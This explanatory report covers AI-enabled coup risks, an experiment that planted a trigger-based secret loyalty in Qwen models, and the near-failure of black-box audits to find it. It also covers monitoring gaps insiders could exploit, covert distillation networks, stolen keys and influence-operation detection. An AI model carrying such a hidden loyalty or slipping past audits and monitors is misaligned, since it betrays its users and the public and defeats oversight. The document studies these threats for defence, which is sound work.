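Executives are particularly hard insiders to guard against. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review of their own conduct. Junior engineers are also a risk because they work directly with the models and training data and attract less attention.

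Companies already keep records that could expose either, but hardly anyone reads them. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. The monitors may well filter out most false alarms, but a log that only AI reads offers little protection if the person under suspicion also controls the monitors.

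Forethought recommends requiring several people's approval for access to models without safeguards, and having different teams control different stages of development. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model and storing copies in several safe places. Checking a model against its fingerprint would reveal whether anyone had altered it after it was finished, but not whether anyone had tampered with it during training.

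### Signs that the scenarios suggest

Nobody has observed a coup of the kind Forethought describes. The signs below are inferences from its scenarios.

| Sign | Risk factor | Who could notice it | Ordinary explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The strongest model is available to only a few people | Exclusive access | Employees who lose access, the board | The model is dangerous or unfinished |
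| A large share of the computing power goes to a project nobody can identify | Exclusive access, secret loyalty | Engineers, finance staff, the data centre | A confidential product, or a training run that had to restart |
| A model's instructions change to favour one person | Singular or secret loyalty | Staff who can see the changes, users who compare answers | A badly worded correction |
| Record-keeping stops for certain users | All three | Security staff, auditors | Legal advice, privacy or classified work |
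| One company supplies the AI for all critical systems | Secret loyalty | Purchasing officials, legislators, rival firms | It has the best or cheapest product |
| AI replaces the staff of a body that checks the government | Singular loyalty | The staff, legislators, the public | A backlog or a budget cut |

Restricted access to AI models is already common. In 2026 Anthropic at first limited its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to its own staff and selected organisations that could use it to fix flaws in their software. Anthropic announced the restriction and explained why. A restriction that a company hid from its board would deserve more suspicion.

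The nearest real example of altered loyalties is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended. Davidson told AXRP that Musk was also changing Grok's instructions to promote political views he liked. Neither case is evidence of a planned coup, but the first shows that outsiders can sometimes notice a model's deference to one person by watching how it answers.

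Some of these signs could appear together. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company asks to use an unreleased model without safeguards or logging, and reserves a third of the company's chips for a project that is not in the budget. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a secret merger or an urgent security repair. The head of security could agree on condition that a second person approves the access and the company keeps a sealed log that the board can open later. An honest executive would lose very little by accepting these conditions, so a refusal would be a reason to tell the board at once.

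A government could check its own records for two of the signs, reliance on a single supplier and the replacement of officials. To detect the others, it would depend on the provider, a whistleblower or a legal duty to disclose. According to Forethought, no rule in April 2025 required companies to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally. Legislators and auditors would also need copies of the government's records, in case the head of state is the one attempting the coup.

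### An experiment with secret loyalties

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a secret loyalty into three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) and tested how well auditors could detect it.

The altered models behaved normally in almost every conversation. But when a user had extreme views that would benefit one particular politician if acted on, the models encouraged acts such as political violence or sabotage in about 70% of test conversations, regardless of model size. When the conversation concerned a different politician, they did so in at most 1% of conversations.

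The auditors could question the models but not examine their inner workings. They tried five scripted methods, with 30 answers per method, at access levels that differed in how much the auditor knew.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection rate for the three main models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The same, plus the situation that triggers the behaviour | 0% |
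| 4 | The same as level 2, plus the beneficiary | 0% to 17%, depending on model and method |
| 5 | The trigger and the beneficiary | No longer a real test of detection |

The best result was five answers out of 30 (17%), which came from asking the middle-sized model directly about its loyalty when the auditor already knew the politician's name. The auditors who knew only the trigger found nothing.

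Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a program that conducts its own test conversations. Without the beneficiary's name, it could not reliably tell the altered models from ordinary ones. At level 5, hand-checked transcripts showed the behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest and largest models and 50% with the middle one. But an unaltered copy of the smallest model gave similar answers 70% of the time, so an auditor comparing it with the altered version could easily have flagged the wrong one.

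Testing every possible beneficiary could take 200,000 conversations, assuming 200 candidates, 50 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination. The list of people who could profit from a coup is much shorter, and might start with the provider's chief executive and the head of state. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats the specific beneficiary as something defenders can exploit. An auditor can ask the same questions about several comparable people and compare the answers. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the middle-sized model at level 5, their scripted tests detected the behaviour in 18% of answers for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for four other politicians.

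Checking the training data worked better. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes tampered data as one way to give a model a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of several training datasets for signs of concern, on a scale of one to five.

| Share of the data that was tampered with | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, actually tampered with |
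| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Lamerton and Roger argue that even one correct flag is enough to start an investigation. But the check also raised two false alarms in every 100 conversations, which would mean about 20,000 in a set of a million, though samples this small give only a rough idea. It also missed more than half of the tampered conversations expected in the first sample. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that inspecting the content of training data is not enough, because harmful data can look innocent.

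The experiment probably understates what a provider could learn about its own models. Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that examine a model's inner workings, which have detected simpler kinds of hidden behaviour. The loyalty was also crude and less reliable in unfamiliar conversations, but a well-resourced attacker could do better than two researchers with small models. The results are a good reason to distrust an audit that consists only of questioning the model, but they don't show that anyone has tampered with a commercial model.

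### Rules that tell a model to refuse

A provider can also train its models to refuse to help with a coup. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude requires it to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks. If this works, Claude would act like a soldier who refuses an unlawful order.

The rule has limits. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* covers the company's mainline models and acknowledges that some specialised ones do not fully fit it, and a plotter in government would probably use a specialised model. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, since the company is still learning what it should contain. That is sensible, but it means the people the rule is supposed to restrain can change it. Lawfare makes the related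 criticism that a real constitution limits the ruler's power, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do.

OpenAI is more cautious about letting models judge their users' purposes. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if the company trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions at a very broad level. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's rules for how models should behave, does set red lines against severe harms such as crimes against humanity. OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective. This addresses one of the signs in the table, but outsiders would need to see the instructions to check that OpenAI is keeping its promise.

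Many steps towards a coup are legal on their own, so a model may not recognise them. A user might ask which judges are about to retire, request a draft emergency decree the next day, and ask a week later how quickly the parliament can reconvene. A law professor writing a textbook could make the same three requests. Forethought recommends that reviewers look for patterns across many sessions and compare them with the user's official duties. These checks might still be inconclusive for a ministry's lawyer, whose duties could include all three tasks.

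It is also unclear whom a model should obey when a president and a court disagree about what the law says. One option is to train the model to follow what an official committee would probably decide. But Forethought points out that if every AI system in the country deferred to the committee, the committee itself could stage a coup. An AI workforce might obey a supreme court that claimed the powers of the president and parliament, even though people would ignore such a court.

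Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the opposite worry, that strict obedience to the law could make a bad government impossible to remove. The United States, for example, exists because colonists broke British law. Davidson agreed that even a sensible reading of today's laws might lock in too much, and said that automating an army means deciding in advance whom it will support in a constitutional crisis.

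### Could leaders fill the safeguards with allies?

Forethought's other remedies are to share the most dangerous capabilities with trusted outsiders, buy critical systems from several suppliers, and give independent auditors deep access to the models. Someone has to choose those outsiders, suppliers and auditors, and a leader planning to seize power could choose allies and describe the result as oversight.

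The problem with shared access is deciding who counts as trusted. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI now opposes the concentration of power in a few companies. But a company that shares its models voluntarily still decides who gets them. Forethought's proposal is harder to abuse because it includes legislators from all major parties. At least while elections are fair, it is much easier for a president to choose which experts to invite than to choose who leads the opposition.

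Several AI suppliers can check one another. Davidson suggested that one company's AI could control a military robot while another's could shut it down. Two suppliers that build on the same model would not provide this protection, since their AIs could share the same hidden loyalty. A government could also weaken this protection by choosing only companies that accept its terms. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic showed how a dispute over terms can reduce the number of suppliers, though it was not evidence of a plot.

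Banerjee and Aarne warn that government assessments of political bias "can easily become politicized", because people disagree about what is neutral. A leader could use such an assessment to declare a critic's model disloyal and ban it. An audit for secret loyalty requires less judgment if it compares how a model treats several named people, particularly if auditors chosen by different parties can repeat the test.

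The objection is strongest against a measure that gives a single body the final word, and weaker where several bodies can each inspect or block something. Suppose that five officials must approve any order to send military robots into the capital, and one of them is the president's ally. The ally cannot issue the order alone. But if the president can dismiss all five, the rule offers little protection, so the power to appoint and dismiss the officials matters more than their number.

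Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. It replies that many potential plotters are opportunists who would never try without the chance, and that a government cannot alter a supplier's contract terms on its own. The first point is convincing. The second looks weaker now that the Pentagon has replaced a supplier whose terms it disliked. Forethought also hopes that leaders will support safeguards because they don't know who will be able to seize power. That may persuade politicians years in advance, but a president who already commands a robot army knows that removing the safeguards would benefit the president.

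In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI acknowledges that government use of AI can concentrate state power and says that accountable democratic institutions should set the limits. This is a good rule as long as the institutions remain accountable. It is therefore safest to choose their members before a crisis, when no one is asking for emergency powers.

### Reasons to doubt the threat

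*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself show that catastrophe or permanent loss of control will follow. Anyone who predicts either has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Forethought's explanation is that AI would replace the soldiers, officials and workers who might resist. But this explanation relies on a series of forecasts about machines that do not yet exist, and armies could decide to keep people in the most sensitive positions.

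Filan asked why other people would not use their own AI to stop a plot. Forethought agrees that a takeover would still be hard if everyone had the same capabilities, so its argument depends on one group getting well ahead. In April 2025, Forethought noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a difficult science benchmark. That is a small group, but each company would have a strong reason to expose a rival's plot.

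When Filan asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said about 10% and called the number "very made up". The reasoning involved roughly two uncertain steps, at 40% each. An executive or official would have to attempt something egregious before adequate checks were in place, and the attempt would have to work. Multiplying the two gives 16%, or 4% if each step is put at 20%. Davidson also thought the total might need to be higher, because a company and a government could each attempt a coup separately.

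## Resold access, stolen keys and networks of accounts

A chief executive or defence minister plotting a coup can use an AI model openly as part of the job, but people whom a provider refuses to serve have to get access another way. They may buy it from an unauthorised reseller, open accounts under false names, or steal a paying customer's API key, the password that lets the customer's software use the model. The provider's usage records are then linked to the wrong person.

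The largest known networks of this kind served Chinese companies that wanted to copy American models. These cases are the best evidence of how one hidden customer can use thousands of accounts. They are relevant even though copying models has nothing to do with elections or coups, because resellers will pass on anyone's requests.

### One customer behind thousands of accounts

Distillation means training an AI model to imitate a stronger one, using the stronger model's answers to a large set of questions. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

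In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of covertly distilling Claude. It attributed the largest campaign to people affiliated with Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in that campaign between May and July 2026, each a request and an answer. At the campaign's peak there were nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

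The accounts appeared to be run together, though they were set up to Look like those of thousands of unrelated people, with disposable email addresses, virtual cards and home internet addresses. Their requests all included the same added instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning in a form that software could save as training data. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, and unrelated customers would have had no reason to move together.

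Anthropic tries to trace such a network to one organisation instead of banning its accounts one at a time. It has high confidence that Alibaba was behind this one, but it has not published the evidence linking the accounts to the company. Identifying who is behind a cluster of accounts is harder than finding the cluster, because accounts that share traces may have only a reseller in common. Some of the accounts in this network also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If an investigator links 500 accounts that write political posts, those accounts could serve a single client or as many as 500.

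Anthropic had given a smaller count in a letter dated 10 June, which Reuters saw. According to Euronext, Anthropic wrote that the campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The two counts cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together.

### Has Alibaba denied it?

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. It also did not respond to Chen and Zhang (2026) for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, their article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who attributed the accusation to American anxiety about losing technological dominance. Tian is not a neutral observer, because Anthropic accused SenseTime too in September. ThePrint's *Anthropic disrupts Russian,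 Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported the figure of 151 million without a reply from Alibaba.

The Chinese government issued a denial about a different company, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The Ministry of Commerce said that claims that Moonshot had distilled American models "lack any actual evidence", according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by the American research centre CSET. CSET notes that the ministry also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

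Three American security agencies support part of Anthropic's account. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) list Alibaba among six companies and say that it distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, months before the campaign Anthropic measured. AsiaOne reports that Alibaba researchers have also published a paper on training small Qwen models with material from OpenAI's GPT-4, but the paper is not evidence of fake accounts. Anthropic is probably right about who was responsible, but it is the only source for the 151 million figure.

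### Why volume finds copying but misses propaganda

The Bangladeshi fake-news operation also used a cluster of accounts, but a tiny one, with one person running 29 Claude accounts. They produced fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions, for a total of at least 3,300 items, including 1,500 headlines. On its busiest day, the Alibaba-linked network completed 3,300 exchanges in about a minute and a half.

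The averages below assume that every account was active every day, so the real figures on busy days were probably higher.

| Case | Accounts | Total | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba-linked, busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million exchanges | About 850 |
| Alibaba-linked, 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 | 28.8 million exchanges | About 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 requests | About 13 |
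| Moonshot, 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests | About 6 |
| Bangladesh, length unknown | 29 | At least 3,300 items | Unknown (about 114 items per account in total) |

Someone who asks a chatbot 26 questions a day just looks like a keen user, so even the copying was only conspicuous once somebody had connected the accounts and added up their traffic. The total was then very hard to explain innocently, because hardly any customer needs 28.8 million answers with the same instruction attached.

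Copying on this scale always produces a large total number of answers, since the answers are what the copier wants, but smaller efforts do not. AsiaOne describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to help train a version of Qwen. A volume limit that missed the Bangladeshi operation could easily miss copying on that smaller scale too.

A single false story can damage a candidate, and the Chinese police academy student needed only one successful request to get a list of ten people for "control". If a provider lowered its limit enough to catch 3,300 items, it would also catch online shops, translators and newsrooms.

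The Bangladeshi operation was recognisable from its text. The stories promoted the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The actor wanted the stories to be "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers with limited literacy. Anthropic found no evidence that the party had directed or paid for the work. It rated the operation Category Three on the Breakout Scale because matching videos appeared on several platforms. Category Two fits at least as well, because Anthropic found no sign that the videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

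Another clue, specific to YouTube, was that the actor's software scheduled videos a month or more in advance, which is normal for cookery lessons but unusual for news.

Regular batches are a weaker clue than they might seem. In Kenya, an actor had Claude write sets of exactly 50 tweets that praised the energy minister and claimed the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The actor used the same template to advertise shops. The actor had only one account, so Anthropic had no cluster to find. Anthropic started looking after OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform.

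### Resellers and the people who use them

Many people buy resold access for ordinary reasons. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes Chinese developers and enthusiasts looking for the cheapest route to American models, and cites research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab on the proxy services that openly sell this access. A dissident in a country that Anthropic does not serve might use the same reseller as a police contractor. The fact that an account belongs to a reseller is therefore very weak evidence of a political purpose.

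The reseller itself may know a great deal, because the prompts and answers pass through its computers. Some resellers save them to sell. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude to train its models. Another Chinese lab, MiniMax, set up a proxy service through a shell company that had no obvious link to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic suspects that MiniMax wanted the customers' conversations. The most complete records of an actor's usage could therefore be held by a company that does not want to explain how it got them.

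Customers cannot always tell which model they are using. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to a different model under the name Claude, and also stole its customers' login details. Anthropic would have had no record of the conversations with that model.

Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, then saved answers as training data. One Moonshot customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Engineers using DeepSeek were building a system for a city's police that compared people's movements with police records. The customer and the engineers thought they were using a Chinese model, but they were showing their work to an American company.

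Anthropic learned of this surveillance only because two of its competitors were copying Claude. It could read the requests, but the accounts belonged to a proxy network, so it had to work out from the content who had written them. The names on the accounts would not have helped a government identify the writers.

### When the records name an innocent customer

When someone uses a stolen key, the account is in the name of a real customer who has done nothing wrong. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money for it, took AI keys during several break-ins. According to Anthropic, they used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The keys came from customers' systems, and the attackers did not break into Anthropic's own.

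Three weeks would cover the end of most election campaigns, and the hacker who took about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform did use stolen keys against political targets. In spring 2026 the hacker, who spoke French and worked alone, went after 42 European parties, media outlets and related organisations and got into at least 14 of them. The operation ran for a month, entirely on stolen keys. The hacker switched between several keys, so the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

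The hacker also took details of party donors and members, combined them with data from older leaks, and published a service where people could look up supporters of a political movement by name. An investigator who relied on the account names would have questioned a series of companies that were themselves victims.

The owner of a stolen key can detect the theft by comparing the usage on its bill with its own software's logs. Requests that were billed but not logged came from somewhere else, possibly a colleague's test or a forgotten program, so a mismatch is only a reason to investigate. A small firm may not check until the monthly bill arrives, when a three-week attack could already be over.

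Customers can also use theft as an excuse for misuse. Suppose a provider finds that a consultancy's key has produced hundreds of posts by invented voters, and the consultancy says the key was stolen. BBS, the Istanbul company that Anthropic linked to the Malaysian platform, suggested something similar about its name and digital assets. Drafts of the posts on the consultancy's staff computers would make theft a poor explanation. Theft is much more likely if the requests came from unfamiliar addresses and the firm had already complained about its bill.

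### What each company could notice

The signs in this table are mostly inferences from the published cases.

| Party | What it could notice | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reseller | A client's prompts, payments and working hours | A developer looking for a lower price |
| Cloud host | A new customer that uses its full allowance on the first day | A company moving existing software from another cloud |
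| Payment firm | Hundreds of virtual cards from one source, all paying one AI company | An employer that gives each member of staff a card |
| Key owner | Usage on the bill that is missing from its own logs | A forgotten test |
| Provider | The same unusual instruction in many accounts | A popular app that adds it for every user |

A payment firm could find a large network of accounts without reading any prompts, but it would not know whether they were being used to write propaganda or software. The reseller could tell, but it would lose a customer by reporting it. Know-your-customer rules, which require a company to establish who its customers are, would help only if resellers obeyed them. Anthropic can already make suspicious accounts verify their identity, but this may not expose someone using a stolen key, because the account's owner may be legitimate.

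The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one subscriber would normally produce. These checks are designed to detect copying, and the Bangladeshi operation might well have passed both. The agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers of several companies' models to compare what they see. Such comparisons would be more useful against propaganda, because the Bangladeshi actor probably took the image descriptions to another company's model.

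They also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. This could be dangerous if the suspicion is wrong. For example, an election office would notice if it lost its account, but it may publish slightly worse translations of its polling instructions without noticing the difference.

### Models on rented or private machines

All of these checks depend on the actor using a company's service. An actor can instead download an open-weight model and run it on a rented server or a private computer. The developer then never sees the prompts, and cannot refuse a request, close an account or warn anybody.

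These models are widely available. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba's models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months and that other people had made over 300,000 modified versions. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since automated systems often fetch the same model many times. But even if only a tiny fraction of those downloads came from separate users, there would be far more people than anyone could investigate.

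Distillation may also improve the open models. Anthropic warns that a model trained on Claude's answers can gain some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging copies, but the warning is plausible because a copier can leave refusals out of the training data.

The best public evidence of a Russian influence operation running its own models concerns CopyCop, a network of fake news sites. The security company Recorded Future discovered the network in March 2024, when CopyCop was using language models to copy articles from real news outlets and give them a political slant (*Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*). By September 2025, Recorded Future (2025) had identified two modified versions of Meta's Llama 3, both without the usual content restrictions, that the network was probably running itself.

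CopyCop used versions of a small model with 8 billion parameters, far weaker than the frontier models of the time. It still launched more than 200 new websites that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Register* (2025), so fake local news evidently does not need a very capable model. *The Register* adds that Recorded Future has connected CopyCop with John Mark Dougan, who was once a deputy sheriff in Florida and later fled to Moscow. The network's targets included Moldova and Armenia before their parliamentary elections.

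This evidence is more than a year old, and CopyCop may have changed its models since. Other Russian actors were still using American models in 2026, including the one in Bangui and the people behind the Latin American research centre. The published cases cannot show how many others have switched.

Outsiders can still look for what such a network publishes. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* counts more than 300 fake media sites and recommends monitoring new web domains and checking content. Every site needs a domain and a host, whichever model wrote the articles. If the actor rents a server to run the model, the cloud company also knows who pays and how much computing power the server uses, but would not normally read what the model writes.

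A police unit that uses its own computers to sort lists of dissidents doesn't need a website or a rented server. The prompts may exist only on those computers, where the unit's staff can delete them.

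## France and Romania: governments that looked for interference themselves

An influence operation has to publish something, unlike a police unit, which can keep its prompts on its own computers. In 2021 France created an agency, Viginum, to look for covert foreign campaigns in publicly available material. Viginum had 56 staff at the end of 2024 and belongs to the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. It is not an intelligence service and uses only open sources, which do not include AI providers' usage records.

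Romania had to respond to suspected interference midway through a presidential election. In December 2024 its Constitutional Court annulled the vote, two days after the president published intelligence about the campaign.

### What Viginum may collect

Viginum (2025) lists four criteria for foreign digital interference, and an operation has to meet all of them:

- The content is clearly inaccurate or misleading.
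- Someone spreads it, or intends to, by artificial or automated means, deliberately and on a large scale.
- It could harm France's fundamental interests.
- A foreign state or other foreign body is directly or indirectly involved.

A foreign company can satisfy the last criterion, so Viginum does not have to prove that a government gave the orders.

Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, told a closed parliamentary hearing in April 2026 that only about a fifth of operations use invented material, while the rest exploit true material. The record of the hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 68* (2026), also quotes Nicolas Roche, who runs the SGDSN, as saying that supporters of the American MAGA movement rarely meet the criteria because they campaign openly. Testimony at another Assemblée nationale hearing gave most weight to the artificial spread and the potential harm. That emphasis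 is sensible, because a government that could act against any "misleading" post might use the power against its critics.

The foreign criterion is meant to stop the state from monitoring what French people tell each other about politics. But analysts often cannot tell whether an account is foreign until they examine it, so they inevitably examine some French ones.

In 2024 Viginum could collect public posts only from platforms with more than five million monthly visitors in France, and it published the list of 16. It could use sites that require an account, but not closed groups or private messages. It could not use facial or voice recognition, and it had to delete the data within four months. A decree in early 2026 let the agency keep data slightly longer and removed the minimum platform size, because some operations start on very small platforms.

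In return, an ethics committee gained more power to supervise the collection and now publishes an opinion on Viginum's annual report. In 2024, its eight members included judges, journalists and researchers, and they received all of Viginum's analyses. The committee is attached to the SGDSN, which also runs Viginum, so it is not fully independent.

### Following a fake campaign site

Viginum's analysts start with how accounts behave. Gabriel Ferriol, a former head of the agency, told Opexnews that they look for an account that posts around the clock, publishes ten tweets in three minutes or reacts mechanically to another account. A news agency's automatic feed could do all of this, so the analysts then test their findings against the four criteria.

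They also try to find out who posted the material first, by following details that one site shares with another. In June 2024, ten days after President Emmanuel Macron called an early parliamentary election, someone registered a web address almost identical to that of his coalition. The site offered voters a €100 "Macron bonus" for their votes. Viginum found that the site's server addresses were also linked to a fake Berlin newspaper and were close to those of other sites in CopyCop, the network of fake news sites that probably ran its own language models. This evidence is weak alone, because hosting companies often put unrelated customers on the same server, but Microsoft and Recorded Future also linked the site to CopyCop.

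Brillant said the agency can link an operation to a known network in as little as six hours but can take two and a half months if the network is new, and many election campaigns are over by then.

### Storm-1516

The fake campaign site was part of a Russian network that Microsoft named Storm-1516. In May 2025 SGDSN published Viginum's analysis of 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025. Of these, 35 attacked Ukraine and its leaders. The other 42 attacked Western politicians and exiled Russian dissidents, and at least 20 of those 42 targeted elections in Europe and the United States.

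The operations often followed the same steps. For example, on 29 July 2024 a throwaway YouTube account posted a false sexual allegation against Annalena Baerbock, then Germany's foreign minister. The next day a Nigerian news site published it as an article. From 31 July other accounts spread it and cited the Nigerian site, which made the story look like local reporting.

Throwaway accounts launched 45 of the 77 operations, and CopyCop's sites or social media accounts launched at least 18. In at least half of the operations, foreign news outlets then repeated the story, and Viginum believes the network paid them to do so. At least seven of the articles carried labels such as "sponsored", and one outlet, The South African, admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620.

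Viginum linked 293 websites to CopyCop and confirmed that John Mark Dougan, the former Florida deputy sheriff, was involved. It also found that Storm-1516 had coordinated operations with Prigozhin's old influence organisation. In two cases Storm-1516 promoted websites only days after the organisation registered them, which would have been difficult without coordination.

Viginum was less certain about who gave the orders. The Washington Post had obtained documents from a European intelligence service that named an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, as the network's funder and coordinator. Viginum found a man with a similar name on the programme of a Moscow conference that Dougan also attended. Leaked data also listed a person with the officer's name at the address of GRU headquarters. Viginum still said it could not confirm that the officer or his unit ran Storm-1516.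 More recent leaked files link some of the campaigns to Russia's Presidential Administration, according to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, so both it and the GRU could be involved.

The French government was less cautious about blaming Russia itself. The Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), published the same day as the report, said that Russia had created the network.

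Public exposure did not stop Storm-1516. By April 2026 Viginum had counted more than 160 operations. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reports that Microsoft found more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for the network in the first three months of 2026.

### Measuring coordination in Armenia

Armenia was one of the network's main targets before the country's 2026 parliamentary election. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, examines 45 campaigns and over 1,650 posts on X. It uses a standard method to measure how similar the posts were.

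The method gives each word, or pair of words, a weight equal to how often it appears in a post multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of posts and n is the number that contain it. If there are 100 posts and all of them mention the prime minister, the name gets a weight of zero, because log(1) is zero. A phrase that appears in only five of them gets a multiplier of about 3 (using natural logarithms). Two posts that share rare phrases therefore score much higher than two that share only a subject. Scores run from 0 for posts with no terms in common to 1 for identical posts, and DFRLab treated anything above 0.75 as a sign of coordination.

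The same few accounts repeatedly posted near-identical messages, and six of them did so in eight to twelve campaigns each. DFRLab acknowledges that journalists covering the same event also share vocabulary, and that machine translation of 56 of the 529 messages may have raised some similarity scores. The repetition across campaigns is more convincing than any single match.

DFRLab also compared websites and found two whose pages were 86% similar in structure, whereas unrelated sites usually score below 50%. Some of their Armenian articles contained stray Russian words, occasionally with Armenian endings, which suggests automated translation from Russian. DFRLab concluded that the sites had a common origin, but said this analysis did not by itself show who ran them.

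In a sample of 15 campaigns, 475 posts had 149.5 million views but only about 176,000 likes, shares and other reactions, or one for every 850 views. Some of the views may have come from software or from people scrolling past. About 91% of the posts were in English, and only two of the campaigns used Armenian. Most of the material was therefore probably aimed at foreigners rather than Armenian voters.

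| Question | What public evidence can show | Who could know more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the accounts work together? | Often a clear answer, from repeated text, timing and shared websites | The social network |
| How far did the story spread? | Views, shares and the outlets that repeated it, but not how many people believed it | The social network |
| Where did it come from? | Sometimes a country or a known network | Hosting companies, intelligence services |
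| Which AI model made it? | Usually nothing beyond signs that AI was involved | The provider, unless the actor ran an open-weight model |
| Who paid? | Usually only the last link, such as a "sponsored" label | Banks, intermediaries, people with leaked files |

### Publish now or keep watching

An investigator who exposes an operation early may lose the chance to find out who is behind it. Roche told the hearing that France normally lets an operation run while Viginum traces it, but published its findings quickly during the March 2026 municipal elections. A group of state bodies met weekly and issued a bulletin each Friday, even when it had found nothing.

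Viginum detected four or five large operations during that campaign. It reported fake accounts to the platforms, which cooperated better than usual, and few people saw the material. Viginum quickly recognised Storm-1516 as the source of a smear against a candidate for mayor of Paris, because it knew the network well. Viginum had not yet publicly attributed the attacks on three left-wing candidates, which a newspaper blamed on Israeli companies. In another case, it traced an operation to a private company that seemed to be working for profit. Roche said public sources cannot always show who is behind such a company, and the same problem arose with the vendors in Istanbul and France.

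Roche, whom the government appointed as head of the SGDSN, chaired the group that decided what to publish. He acknowledged that France had not decided how independent the arrangement should be for the 2027 presidential election.

### Romania annuls an election

Roche said France's main concern was to avoid "the Romanian situation". On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had barely registered in polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry.

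The notes described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them had existed since 2016 but had hardly posted before those two weeks. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu, although he had declared no campaign spending. The notes also listed more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems, but did not show that anyone had changed a vote.

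This was good evidence of a coordinated campaign with hidden funding. The notes contained much weaker evidence that Russia had organised it, mainly similarities to earlier Russian operations. Later that month the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced payment for part of the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The party denied promoting Georgescu. Russia could still have been involved, since someone else could have exploited the campaign, but the payment shows why it is risky to infer who sponsored a campaign from who benefited.

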